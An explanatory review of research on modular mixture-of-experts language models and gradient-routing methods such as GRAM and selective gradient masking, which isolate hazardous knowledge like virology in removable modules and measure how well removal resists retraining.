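A small pool forces the tokens of a document to share a few experts, while a pool of all 127 gives an ordinary MoE model. Wang and colleagues first fixed the pool size at 32, but the model then worked well only with about 32 experts. The final design gives each document a random pool size between 8 and 127. The table shows scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, for models trained on 130 billion tokens.

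| Pool size in training | 8 experts kept | 16 | 32 | 64 | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

When the pool size was fixed during training, the full model did worse than its own 32-expert subsets, presumably because no token had been routed with all the experts available. Randomizing the pool size fixed this and also improved results at all the other sizes.

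The shared expert matters less. Wang and colleagues report that it improves performance, but in their fixed-pool models it raised the full model's score by 1.7 points and lowered the subsets' scores by 0.4 to 0.9. After finetuning, these differences nearly disappeared.

### Whether the full model matches an ordinary one

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final annealing phase, in which the updates gradually shrink. The ordinary model has the same architecture and was trained on the same data. It is a strong baseline, since it beats OLMoE, an older open model trained on five trillion tokens of the same data, on four of five sets of tests.

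| Test | EMO, 1 trillion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion | EMO, 130 billion | Ordinary, 130 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 | 60.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 57.9 | 59.7 | 49.2 | 51.0 |
| MMLU | 42.8 | 42.4 | 38.1 | 37.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 18.5 | 19.3 | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 12.0 | 13.9 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

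EMO scores lower than the ordinary model on four of the five rows, and about one point lower on average across all five. Wang and colleagues write that EMO matches the ordinary model, which is roughly right. The GSM8K gap could be chance, as it amounts to about 25 of some 1,300 questions. But EMO is also behind on the same four rows in the shorter training runs, so it probably is slightly worse. The difference is largest where the model has to write out an answer.

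### What a subset keeps

Wang and colleagues chose the subset of experts for each subject by average routing probability, one of the simple pruning rules described earlier. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU into broader categories such as physics, law and health, and used 40% of the questions in each category to choose experts and the other 60% for testing. These scores were measured without any finetuning.

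| Experts kept | MMLU, EMO | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU-Pro, EMO | MMLU-Pro, ordinary | GSM8K, EMO | GSM8K, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.4 | 18.5 | 19.3 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 39.4 | 18.2 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 4.9 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 30.8 | 17.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 24.6 | 16.6 | 9.5 | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 22.7 | 14.7 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that the ordinary model loses about 10 points when it keeps a quarter of its experts and 15 when it keeps an eighth, while EMO loses 1 and 3. This difference is far too large to be noise. With 16 experts, the ordinary model does about as well as guessing on MMLU, where each question has four options.

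The small losses are somewhat more significant when measured against the full model's margin over chance. Guessing gives 25 on MMLU, so EMO's 42.8 is only 17.8 points above chance. A loss of 1.4 points with 32 experts is 8% of that margin, and a loss of 2.9 points with 16 experts is 16%. A larger model would have a larger margin, and nobody knows yet whether its losses would stay at one to three points or grow in proportion.

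The models' answers to one GSM8K problem illustrate how they fail. The problem is to find the yearly cost of four $15 car washes a month. With 32 experts, EMO calculated $60 a month and $720 a year, while the ordinary model stopped at the monthly cost of $60. With 8 experts, EMO also answered $60, in fluent sentences, while the ordinary model produced a long string of repeated digits. EMO's mistakes are therefore harder to notice when a subset is too small.

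Finetuning helps the ordinary model more than it helps EMO, but EMO still scores higher. After finetuning on GSM8K's training problems, the ordinary model's 32-expert subset scored 22.4, up from 2.4, while EMO's scored 27.5. EMO's 16-expert subset scored 28.3, about the same as its full model's 27.8.

### Subsets and small models of the same size

An operator with little memory could instead use a model that was small from the start. Wang and colleagues trained two such models for comparison, each on 130 billion tokens. One is an ordinary MoE model with 32 experts per layer. The other is a dense model, with a single feed-forward network per layer, that takes about as much memory as an 8-expert subset. The table compares their scores after finetuning with those of EMO trained on the same number of tokens.

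| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO, 32 of 128 experts | 38.5 | 16.3 | 14.3 |
| Ordinary MoE, trained with 32 experts | 37.1 | 14.7 | 15.5 |
| EMO, 8 of 128 experts | 34.5 | 14.1 | 13.3 |
| Dense model | 33.2 | 12.7 | 7.6 |

EMO's subsets outperform the small models in five of the six comparisons. The exception is GSM8K with 32 experts, although Wang and colleagues state that the subsets match or outperform the small models on all tasks. They did not train small models on a trillion tokens, so the results may differ after longer training.

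The averages also leave out MMLU's catch-all category, "other", for subjects that fit nowhere else. Before finetuning, EMO's 32-expert subset scored 39.8 on this category, compared with 50.1 for the small MoE model and 52.2 for the full EMO. The 8-expert subset scored 29.8, compared with 45.4 for the dense model. Wang and colleagues argue that the category isn't a specific task and that the poor result confirms that EMO's abilities are localised. Both points are reasonable, but an operator who has a good subset for a known subject should be wary of using one for requests that could be about anything, because a small general model is much better for those.

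### Choosing the experts for a task

The rule for ranking experts matters much less for EMO than for ordinary models, where it can determine whether a pruned model works at all. Wang and colleagues compared ranking by routing probability with EASY-EP, the pruning rule that also takes each expert's output into account. EASY-EP did better on the ordinary model when many experts remained, but it could not prevent the collapse at small sizes. On EMO, the two rules did about equally well. When experts were picked at random, both models soon fell to the level of guessing, so the performance of EMO's 32-expert subsets depends on which experts they contain.

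Choosing the experts also takes very little data. A subset chosen with one example prompt was about as good as one chosen with all the available examples. That prompt contained six questions for MMLU and nine for GSM8K, all but the last already solved. When each prompt contained only one question, five prompts were enough to keep the loss modest. On GSM8K, fewer examples gave slightly better subsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that averaging over many examples makes the choice of experts less precise.

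### Subjects instead of word types

Earlier work found that ordinary routers respond mostly to the kind of word. *RouterInterp* (2026) measured how often experts in an ordinary model received tokens from each source in a large text collection. Most experts received tokens from each source at or below that source's share of the collection. It cites the same finding for Mixtral, whose routing followed syntax more closely than topic.

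To see whether EMO is different, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 training documents and grouped the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, then labeled each cluster.

| Some large clusters in the ordinary model | Share of tokens | Some large clusters in EMO | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments of words | 6.0% | Film, music, TV and book reviews | 5.1% |
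| Prepositions | 5.1% | Health, medical and wellness | 4.1% |
| Proper names | 3.9% | Spam, adult content and gambling | 4.1% |
| Forms of "to be" | 3.8% | News reporting | 3.7% |
| Source code | 3.1% | Source code | 3.4% |

The ordinary model's main cluster for one health article was "possessives and definite articles", which would also appear in any other text that uses "your" or "the". EMO put nearly all of the article in its health cluster. Each model also has at least one cluster of the other kind. The ordinary model has one for society and institutions, and EMO has one for the ends of sentences and paragraphs.

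EMO's routing reflects a document's subject from early on. The first token of every document goes to a cluster of its own because the model has no context yet. In most documents, the routing switches to a particular pattern at the second token and often keeps it to the end.

A comparison with topics that people had defined supports the same conclusion without relying on an AI's labels. For each of 24 topics of web pages, Wang and colleagues averaged the router's probabilities and compared the results between topics, on a scale where 1 means identical use of experts. Most pairs of topics scored above 0.6 in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO. Related topics, as one would hope, were more alike than unrelated ones. The separation was weak in the early layers of both models and clearest in the later ones, so early layers may have less to gain from the pool. (The paper describes the sample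 as 20 million documents, but the code that Wang and colleagues published draws about 20 million tokens.)

### ModuleFormer, an earlier attempt without labels

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, had already tried to get modules from unlabelled text. Their model splits attention as well as the feed-forward networks into modules, with 16 attention modules and 32 feed-forward modules per layer. In place of the usual balancing penalty, it trains with

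$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = -H(m) + H(m \mid x).$$

$H$ is entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one module and highest when it is spread evenly. $H(m)$ measures the spread over the whole batch, and $H(m \mid x)$ measures the average spread for a single token. Training lowers the loss by using all modules equally across the batch while concentrating each token's probability on few modules.

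This loss treats every token separately. With four modules, it reaches its minimum of $-\log 4$, about −1.39, whenever each token goes to one module with certainty and the modules share the tokens equally. Sorting tokens by subject can meet that condition, but so can sorting them by part of speech, with all nouns going to one module and all verbs to another. EMO's pool, at least when it is small, prevents sorting by part of speech because a document's nouns and verbs have to use the same few experts.

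Even so, Shen and colleagues found some separation by subject. With their loss, module use differed more between text sources than with an ordinary balancing loss, and accuracy was similar. To build a smaller model for code, they finetuned on 15 billion tokens of Python, with an added penalty on $H(m)$ to concentrate the work on fewer modules, and then deleted the rarely used ones. They could remove 40% to 50% of the parameters without reducing performance on a set of 164 programming problems. EMO needs no such finetuning and keeps most of its performance with a much smaller share of its experts.

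Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer and found it no better than an ordinary MoE model. Its performance fell sharply when they kept less than 40% of the modules, which agrees with the original results. Shen and colleagues compared ModuleFormer's accuracy and module use with those of a model trained with an ordinary balancing loss, so Wang and colleagues are not quite accurate when they write that it was compared only with dense models. But Shen and colleagues didn't prune the ordinary model, so their results don't show whether the new loss makes subsets of modules more usable.

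Adding a module can change a model's behaviour on unrelated text even when the old modules are unchanged. Shen and colleagues froze ModuleFormer's existing modules and trained new ones only on Vietnamese text. Accuracy rose from 58.4 to 68.0 in Vietnamese but fell from 80.9 to 74.5 in English. They attribute this kind of forgetting to the router, which can send text from the old domain to the new modules. A penalty on the new router weights reduced the loss in English to 2.2 points but also cut the gain in Vietnamese to 4.6.

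### Making a finished model modular

Most people who want a modular model can't train one from scratch, so it matters whether an existing model can be made modular. Wang and colleagues took the ordinary model, already trained on a trillion tokens, and applied the document pools only during the 50 billion tokens of annealing, less than 5% of the total. These are MMLU scores without finetuning.

| Experts kept | Ordinary throughout | Pools only in annealing | Pools throughout (EMO) |
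|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.4 | 42.3 | 42.8 |
| 32 | 30.8 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| 16 | 24.6 | 35.4 | 39.9 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 32.1 | 36.1 |

The result looks better than Wang and colleagues' cautious description of it as signs of modularity. With 32 experts, the late start achieved about three quarters of EMO's gain over the ordinary model, and with 16 experts about 70%. On GSM8K, the full late-start model scored 13.0, between EMO's 12.0 and the ordinary model's 13.9. For a developer who already has a large MoE model, this may be the most useful experiment in the paper, though the method still requires tens of billions of tokens of training.

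In a preliminary trial, Wang and colleagues also finetuned a 32-expert subset separately, then swapped its experts back into the full model. The full model improved but did not do as well as the finetuned subset alone, perhaps partly because the full router still sends some tokens to the 96 experts outside the subset. A team could in principle use this approach to update one subject at a time on smaller machines. Wang and colleagues give no scores for the trial and leave open whether the updated experts make the model worse at anything else.

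### Switching a subject off

So far, all the tests keep the experts for one subject and check that the model can still handle it. Wang and colleagues also propose withholding experts for certain subjects, but they did not test this. A children's app could leave out the experts for spam, gambling and adult content, and a developer could make biomedical experts available only to some users.

Even if 32 experts are enough to preserve a model's knowledge of biology, removing those 32 may not erase it, because the other 96 may hold much of it too. EMO's training gives reason to expect this. It draws pool sizes uniformly between 8 and 127, so only about a fifth of biology documents have a pool of 32 or fewer, and the rest can also train experts outside the top 32. Attention and the shared expert learn from every document, including those on biology.

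In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) ran the kind of test that EMO lacks on an ordinary model, Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer. For each of six kinds of text, they switched off the 16 experts that the model used most disproportionately for that text. They counted a group as a module only if switching it off did more damage to its own subject than switching off 16 random experts, and at most a third as much damage to any other subject as to its own.

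Only the Arabic group clearly passed the test. Without it, perplexity on Arabic rose from 8.2 to 49, while perplexity on English rose by about half. The groups for Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code and general knowledge failed the strictest version of the test, and some results depended on the measure. For example, switching off the mathematics experts looked selective when Salomone and colleagues measured how well the model predicted written solutions. When the model solved problems itself, its mathematics score fell by 16 points and its MMLU-Pro score by 11, although these figures come from only 25 and 80 questions.

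EMO would probably do better on such a test than an ordinary model, because it separates subjects much more. Someone could run the test on the published EMO models by switching off the biomedical experts, measuring performance on biology and every other subject, and comparing the results with those from switching off the same number of experts at random. Before relying on this method for safety, a developer would also have to check how easily a little retraining restores the knowledge.

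EMO has no safety training that a subset could lose, because Wang and colleagues trained it to predict text and finetuned it only on benchmark tasks. If a developer added safety training with the same document pools, refusals might get their own group of experts, as film reviews did. A subset chosen with ordinary mathematics questions could then leave that group out. If refusals instead spread across the groups for all subjects, most subsets would keep them. Nobody has tested which happens.

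## Training a removable module for each kind of hazardous knowledge

In EMO, groups of experts form by themselves, and nothing prevents knowledge of a subject from being stored outside its group. A developer who wants to withhold virology knowledge from most users has to control where the model stores it. Gradient routing does this by letting virology text update only chosen weights, which the developer can later switch off or delete.

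AI companies already restrict hazardous knowledge by training models to refuse harmful requests, screening requests and answers with classifiers, and offering some models only to vetted customers. Roland and colleagues point out that refusals and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model, where a clever prompt may still reach it, and that vetting applies to whole models rather than to single subjects. Classifiers also block harmless work. A vaccine researcher may well need help with virology and toxicology, but Anthropic still barred both on its Claude Fable 5 model when it cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

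Data filtering keeps hazardous text out of training, so prompts can uncover little of it. But each training run produces a single model with a fixed set of subjects, and different users need different sets. Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, gives the example of a pharmaceutical researcher who needs chemistry and biology, a security analyst who needs hacking techniques, and a schoolteacher who needs none of these. If each of $n$ subjects can be included or left out, there are $2^n$ possible models, and filtering needs a full training run for each. Four subjects give 16 models, and Nardo's list of 15 gives 32,768. Nobody would want most of those combinations, but even five full training runs would be very expensive for a leading model.

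Filtering also depends on finding the hazardous text. One classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of such text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it would have removed over 8% of the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures to show that a developer has to choose between losing useful text and missing dangerous text.

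### Choosing which weights learn from which text

During training, a program computes a gradient for every weight. The gradient shows how a small change in that weight would change the prediction error, and the program moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, added a switch to this step. In its simplest form, training on a text $z$ changes weight $\theta_j$ by the rule

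$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\,m_j(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $L$ is the error, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $m_j(z)$ is 1 if this text may update this weight and 0 if it may not. The model still uses all its weights to make the prediction.

In a small test, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about forests from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands made up 20% of the data. The method has three steps:

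1. Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On chosen words in forest stories, slow, stop or even reverse learning in those layers' original neurons, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then briefly finetune the model on other stories to repair the damage.

Filtering was the hardest method to undo by retraining when every forest story had a label, but gradient routing removed more when some labels were missing. With half the stories labelled, gradient routing raised the error on forest stories by about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for filtering, according to Nardo's reading of the paper's chart. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

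For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising its error by 1.94 on general web text and 1.69 on biology papers. A short finetuning on web text repaired most of the damage. After retraining on two biology examples as well, the model's error was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above on web text. The gap on biology was almost as large (0.17) when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so the neurons had learned more than those words.

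Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved neurons have learned a useful feature from labelled text, the model also uses that feature to predict similar unlabelled text. This leaves little error for the other weights to reduce, so they learn little about the subject. In another of their models, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in the token's vector. The words most closely tied to that position later included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

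### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In each layer, it reserves 64 feed-forward neurons and one of the 32 attention heads (parallel attention computations) for the hazardous subject. It then handles each training text according to its label.

| Training text | Reserved weights in the prediction | Reserved weights learn | Other weights learn |
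|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | On | Yes | No |
| Labelled harmless | Off | No | Yes |
| Unlabelled | On | Yes | Yes |

Training with the reserved weights off teaches the rest of the model to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The original method blocked gradients partway through the network, which distorted the gradients of weights in earlier layers. The method also let some weights outside the removable module learn from hazardous text. Selective masking first computes all gradients normally, then discards the gradients for weights that should not learn.

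A reader's comment on Nardo's essay raises a difficulty with any such method. The learning signal passes back through the reserved weights to earlier layers, which might then learn the hazardous material themselves. In selective masking this can happen only with unlabelled text, and Shilov and colleagues measured how much it matters. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. That was 144 million tokens. After removal, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

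$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

Filtering would have 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from every token the filter misses. With a removable module, leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models. But even the largest model was tiny, and Spanish is easier to tell apart from English than virology is from medicine.

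Their test on Wikipedia is more realistic. They trained a 254-million-parameter model and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared masking against two filters. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict one also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table converts their results to a common scale, on which 0.05 means that an ordinary model trained on everything reaches the same error with 5% of the full training computation.

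| Test text | Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Other subjects | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and kept much more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. Its advantage over the weak filter is less clear, since it removed a little more biology but lost far more medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues argue that masking still gives the better trade-off, because its error on biology is higher at any level of error on the neighbouring subjects. The filtered models score above 1 on other subjects because their whole training budget was used on the remaining text.

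The removal was also hard to reverse. Retraining the masked model to the level of an ordinary one took 92 million biology tokens, the same as after strict filtering and slightly more than the 85 million after weak filtering. Reversing a method that removes knowledge from a finished model took only 13 million.

For access control, the model also has to be good at biology before the removal, so that vetted users get something useful. With the settings above, the complete model scored only 0.15 on biology, probably because so few weights were allowed to learn from biology articles. Shilov and colleagues then reserved more neurons and let biology text update the embeddings and some other shared weights. This raised the score to 0.70 before removal, and removal still reduced it to 0.12. Some leakage into the shared weights may therefore be worth accepting.

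### How GRAM trains a core and its modules

Roland and colleagues turned this compromise into a setting that the developer can choose. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), uses the layer described at the start, with a small feed-forward module for each hazardous subject beside a large core network. The core includes everything outside the modules, including attention and the embeddings. In their 800-million-parameter model, the core's feed-forward network has 6,400 neurons per layer and each module has 640. Each module has about 49 million parameters across all 24 layers.

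The label on each batch of training text, rather than a router, determines which modules run and which weights are updated, with some randomness.

| Training text | Runs | Always learns | Sometimes learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Core, plus one random module with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ | Core | The random module, when it runs |
| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module | Core, with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ |

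Training uses the probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ (core robustness) to prepare the core to work with or without a module. The other probability, $p_{\text{as}}$ (auxiliary spread), determines how strictly training isolates the subject. Text labelled as virology never changes the core when $p_{\text{as}}$ is 0 and always changes it when $p_{\text{as}}$ is 1.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies the method when it describes the core as frozen whenever the model learns from hazardous text. In the most realistic experiment, $p_{\text{as}}$ was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the hazardous batches. Training also sampled hazardous text at three or four times its share of the data. If each virology paper appeared three times in training, the chance that the core never learned from a given paper was $0.5^3$, or one in eight.

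GRAM therefore offers no guarantee like FlexOlmo's, where private data never changes the shared weights. It probably still works because the core learns from virology papers only while the virology module is running, so the core has little left to learn from whatever the module already predicts well. Only measurement can show how much virology ends up in the core.

### Measuring what the model has lost

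Raw prediction error is hard to interpret, because the first improvements in training come cheaply and later ones take far more computation. Roland and colleagues convert it to a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record its error on a subject at about 100 points during training, and fit a curve to these measurements:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $s$ is the number of training steps, and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are numbers that make the curve fit. Running the curve backwards gives the number of steps at which the ordinary model reached any given error. The compute ratio divides this number for the model under test by the number for the fully trained ordinary model:

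$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{tested}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}.$$

For example, if $A = 8$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $s_0 = 0$, and the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, its final error on virology papers is $8 \times 10{,}000^{-0.1} \approx 3.18$. A GRAM model with its virology module off has an error of 3.35, about 5% higher. The ordinary model reached that error after $(8/3.35)^{10} \approx 6{,}030$ steps, so the compute ratio is about 0.60, which corresponds to losing 40% of the training.

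Knowing ordinary English and general science helps a lot in predicting a virology paper, so even a model that has never seen one scores well above zero. A ratio of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that the model knows 60% of virology, and the fairest comparison is with a filtered model.

A high error might also mean the knowledge is still there but hard to reach. In the elicitation test, Roland and colleagues briefly retrain the reduced model on the missing subject and measure the ratio again. For the larger models, they use about 0.5 million tokens (512 passages of 1,024 tokens) and go through them up to 200 times. They keep the version with the lowest error on separate test text. A large rise in the ratio suggests the knowledge was only suppressed.

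The budget of half a million tokens represents an attacker with limited means. It is perhaps the length of 50 to 100 research papers, and a determined attacker could collect many more. Roland and colleagues expect that with much more data, even a filtered model would recover some knowledge of the subject.

### Children's stories

The first experiment used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four of the topics, including alien encounters and bygone eras, their own modules and trained a 26-million-parameter model with $p_{\text{as}} = 0.3$ and $p_{\text{cr}} = 0.5$. For filtering, they trained five separate models, one without any of the four topics and four that each included one of them. The elicitation test used only 128 stories per topic.

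| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topic removed | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Removal after training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came within about two points of filtering on every measure. DEMix did badly because it has no large core that always runs, so the expert for a rare topic has to learn basic English from very few stories.

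Even filtering reduced the ratio only to 0.78, since a story about aliens is mostly like any other story. The effect is easier to see in the text the models write. In one test story, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

Roland and colleagues also varied $p_{\text{as}}$ on these stories.

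| $p_{\text{as}}$ | General stories | Topic kept | Topic removed | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

As more of the reserved topics reach the core, every score rises, including those for removed topics. The gap between a kept and a removed topic changes much less, falling from 0.19 at a setting of 0 to 0.15 at a setting of 1. The setting mainly lets a developer choose between a better model and more thorough removal.

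The other probability, $p_{\text{cr}}$, needs a moderate value. With $p_{\text{cr}} = 0$, the core never trained on general stories with a module on, and its ratio on them fell from 0.98 with all modules off to 0.87 with one on. With $p_{\text{cr}}$ between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. With $p_{\text{cr}} = 1$, the core always trained with a module on, and switching all modules off lowered the ratio to 0.79.

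The method also worked with more topics. With 20 modules instead of 4, the ratio stayed at about 0.88 for general stories and about 0.9 for kept topics. The ratio for removed topics rose slightly, to at most 0.74 before retraining and 0.84 after.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Real hazardous subjects are rarer in training data and overlap more with useful ones. For the second experiment, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Lisp, an uncommon programming language, stood in for a company's private code. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the virology papers, so that the virology module could not lower its error merely by learning that format.

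GRAM again did about as well as five separately filtered models, both at retaining knowledge and at removing it. The removed knowledge also stayed hard to recover in the elicitation test, while the method applied after training lost most of its effect. With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. Switching a module off mainly made specialist words harder to predict. In a sentence about a herpes virus, for example, it affected words such as "latency" and "viral" but had little effect on ordinary words.

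The operator can also run a module at partial strength by multiplying its output by any number between 0 and 1. The ratio for the module's subject then rises smoothly, while performance on general text stays the same. A company could in principle give partly trusted users a weaker virology module, though nobody has worked out what a user could do with one at half strength.

One GRAM run takes as much computation as one ordinary run. Filtering would need five runs to produce the five configurations in this experiment (none of the four subjects, or one of them), so GRAM uses a fifth of the computation. The saving depends on how many configurations the developer wants, and a company that needs only a full version and a safe version would save half. GRAM also needs less storage, since the model and its four modules have about 1 billion parameters together, compared with 4 billion for five filtered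 models.

### Adapters as an alternative

GRAM's closest rival is a simpler method that uses LoRA adapters. Like the compressed experts described earlier, an adapter is a product of two thin matrices that the model adds to an existing weight matrix.

Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text only, then froze it and trained one adapter per subject, each with as many parameters as a GRAM module. Deleting an adapter restores the base model exactly, and that model was never trained on text labelled as hazardous. Adapters therefore offer a firmer guarantee of removal than GRAM does, as long as the labels are right.

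Adapters also matched GRAM in most tests and needed no more computation for training, so the fivefold saving over filtering does not extend to adapters. With its adapter on, the LoRA model reached about 0.95 on virology, slightly less than GRAM. The experiment may have favoured adapters, because each subject had only 40 million tokens to learn. Roland and colleagues warn that small adapters might not keep up if each subject had much more text.

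The module's architecture matters little. GRAM produced nearly the same results with adapters as with small feed-forward networks, and the rival method's results also barely changed when it used small networks. The differences between the two methods come mostly from when and how the modules learn.

GRAM's modules work together better than adapters do, though Roland and colleagues do not know why. GRAM's performance on virology was the same with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, although it never trained on labelled text with all four on. The adapters interfered with one another, and turning on all four made the model worse in every category. One training run with four GRAM modules can therefore provide all 16 configurations, including one with both virology and cybersecurity for a biosecurity laboratory.

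### Removing single documents

Each new subject needs another module. Fifteen modules of the size used in the 800-million-parameter model would hold about 740 million parameters, nearly as many as the model itself. Fifteen would still be manageable, but a separate module for every document would be too many.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) solve this by letting the modules overlap. In each layer of their 1-billion-parameter model, 500 neurons are always on and another 8,000 form a pool. Each of about six million Wikipedia articles gets its own random set of 100 neurons from the pool, computed from its title. Two articles share only 1.25 of these neurons on average. To withhold an article, the operator never switches on its set.

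When an article's own neurons were switched off, the model could no longer predict most facts that appeared only in that article, but it kept facts that other articles repeated. The result was close to retraining the model without the article. Ghosal and colleagues never freeze the shared neurons. They argue that an article's own neurons learn its particular facts sooner than the shared neurons do, because far fewer other texts change them, and that training then no longer pushes the shared neurons to store those facts.

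This suits a publisher who wants to withdraw an article better than a developer who wants to withhold virology, because removing one virology paper would leave in place anything that other virology papers repeat. The developer could treat a whole subject as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. The operator also has to know which set of neurons to switch on for a given question. Permanently deleting neurons works only for a few articles, since roughly 75,000 articles share each neuron.

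### When half the labels are missing

All the GRAM results so far assume that every text has the right label. Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters after removing the labels from a random half of the data. Filtering and the adapter method treated all the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM ran every module on it and updated all the weights. The researchers also made the modules much smaller for this test, each with 1.25% of an ordinary model's feed-forward parameters.

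| Method | General text | Hazardous subjects removed |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Lower is better in the last column, so GRAM removed far more hazardous knowledge than either alternative, with a small loss in general performance. Filtering fails here because it lets half of the hazardous text into ordinary training. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's result to absorption, in which the labelled virology papers make the virology module specialise in that subject, so that when the model trains on an unlabelled virology paper, that module contributes much of the prediction and does much of the learning. They have not tested this explanation directly.

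The experiment covers missing labels, but wrong labels are a bigger problem. If a classifier confidently marks a virology paper as general text, GRAM trains the core on it, usually without the virology module. To benefit from absorption, a developer has to leave doubtful documents unlabelled, as Shilov and colleagues did when they marked only 10% of Wikipedia's non-biology articles as harmless.

Real classifiers also make systematic errors. They tend to miss unusual documents, such as a dangerous method described in everyday language, and the virology module may not recognise those either. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the topics they still want to study.

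### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

In the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and hazardous text always amounted to 1% of the general text. At each size, they compared GRAM and the adapter method with a filtered model, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects.

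GRAM stayed close to filtering at every model size. Removal was more effective in larger models, which fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve mainly by learning general features of language, which ordinary text teaches as well as specialist papers do. Large models have already learned those features, so more of their progress on nuclear physics comes from papers on nuclear physics.

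The trend is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model with a module off is still better at the removed subject than a smaller one. A lower compute ratio means only that the model is further behind an ordinary model of the same size. If the danger begins at some absolute level of skill, a big enough model might reach that level from general text alone.

Larger models also resisted the elicitation test better, and Anthropic writes that getting around the protection became relatively harder and more expensive with scale. Part of this improvement comes from the test's design, which kept the budget at 0.5 million tokens while the training data grew. The budget equaled about 22% of an ordinary model's training data on each subject at the smallest model size, and 0.2% at the largest. A test whose budget grew with the model would show how much of the improvement is real.

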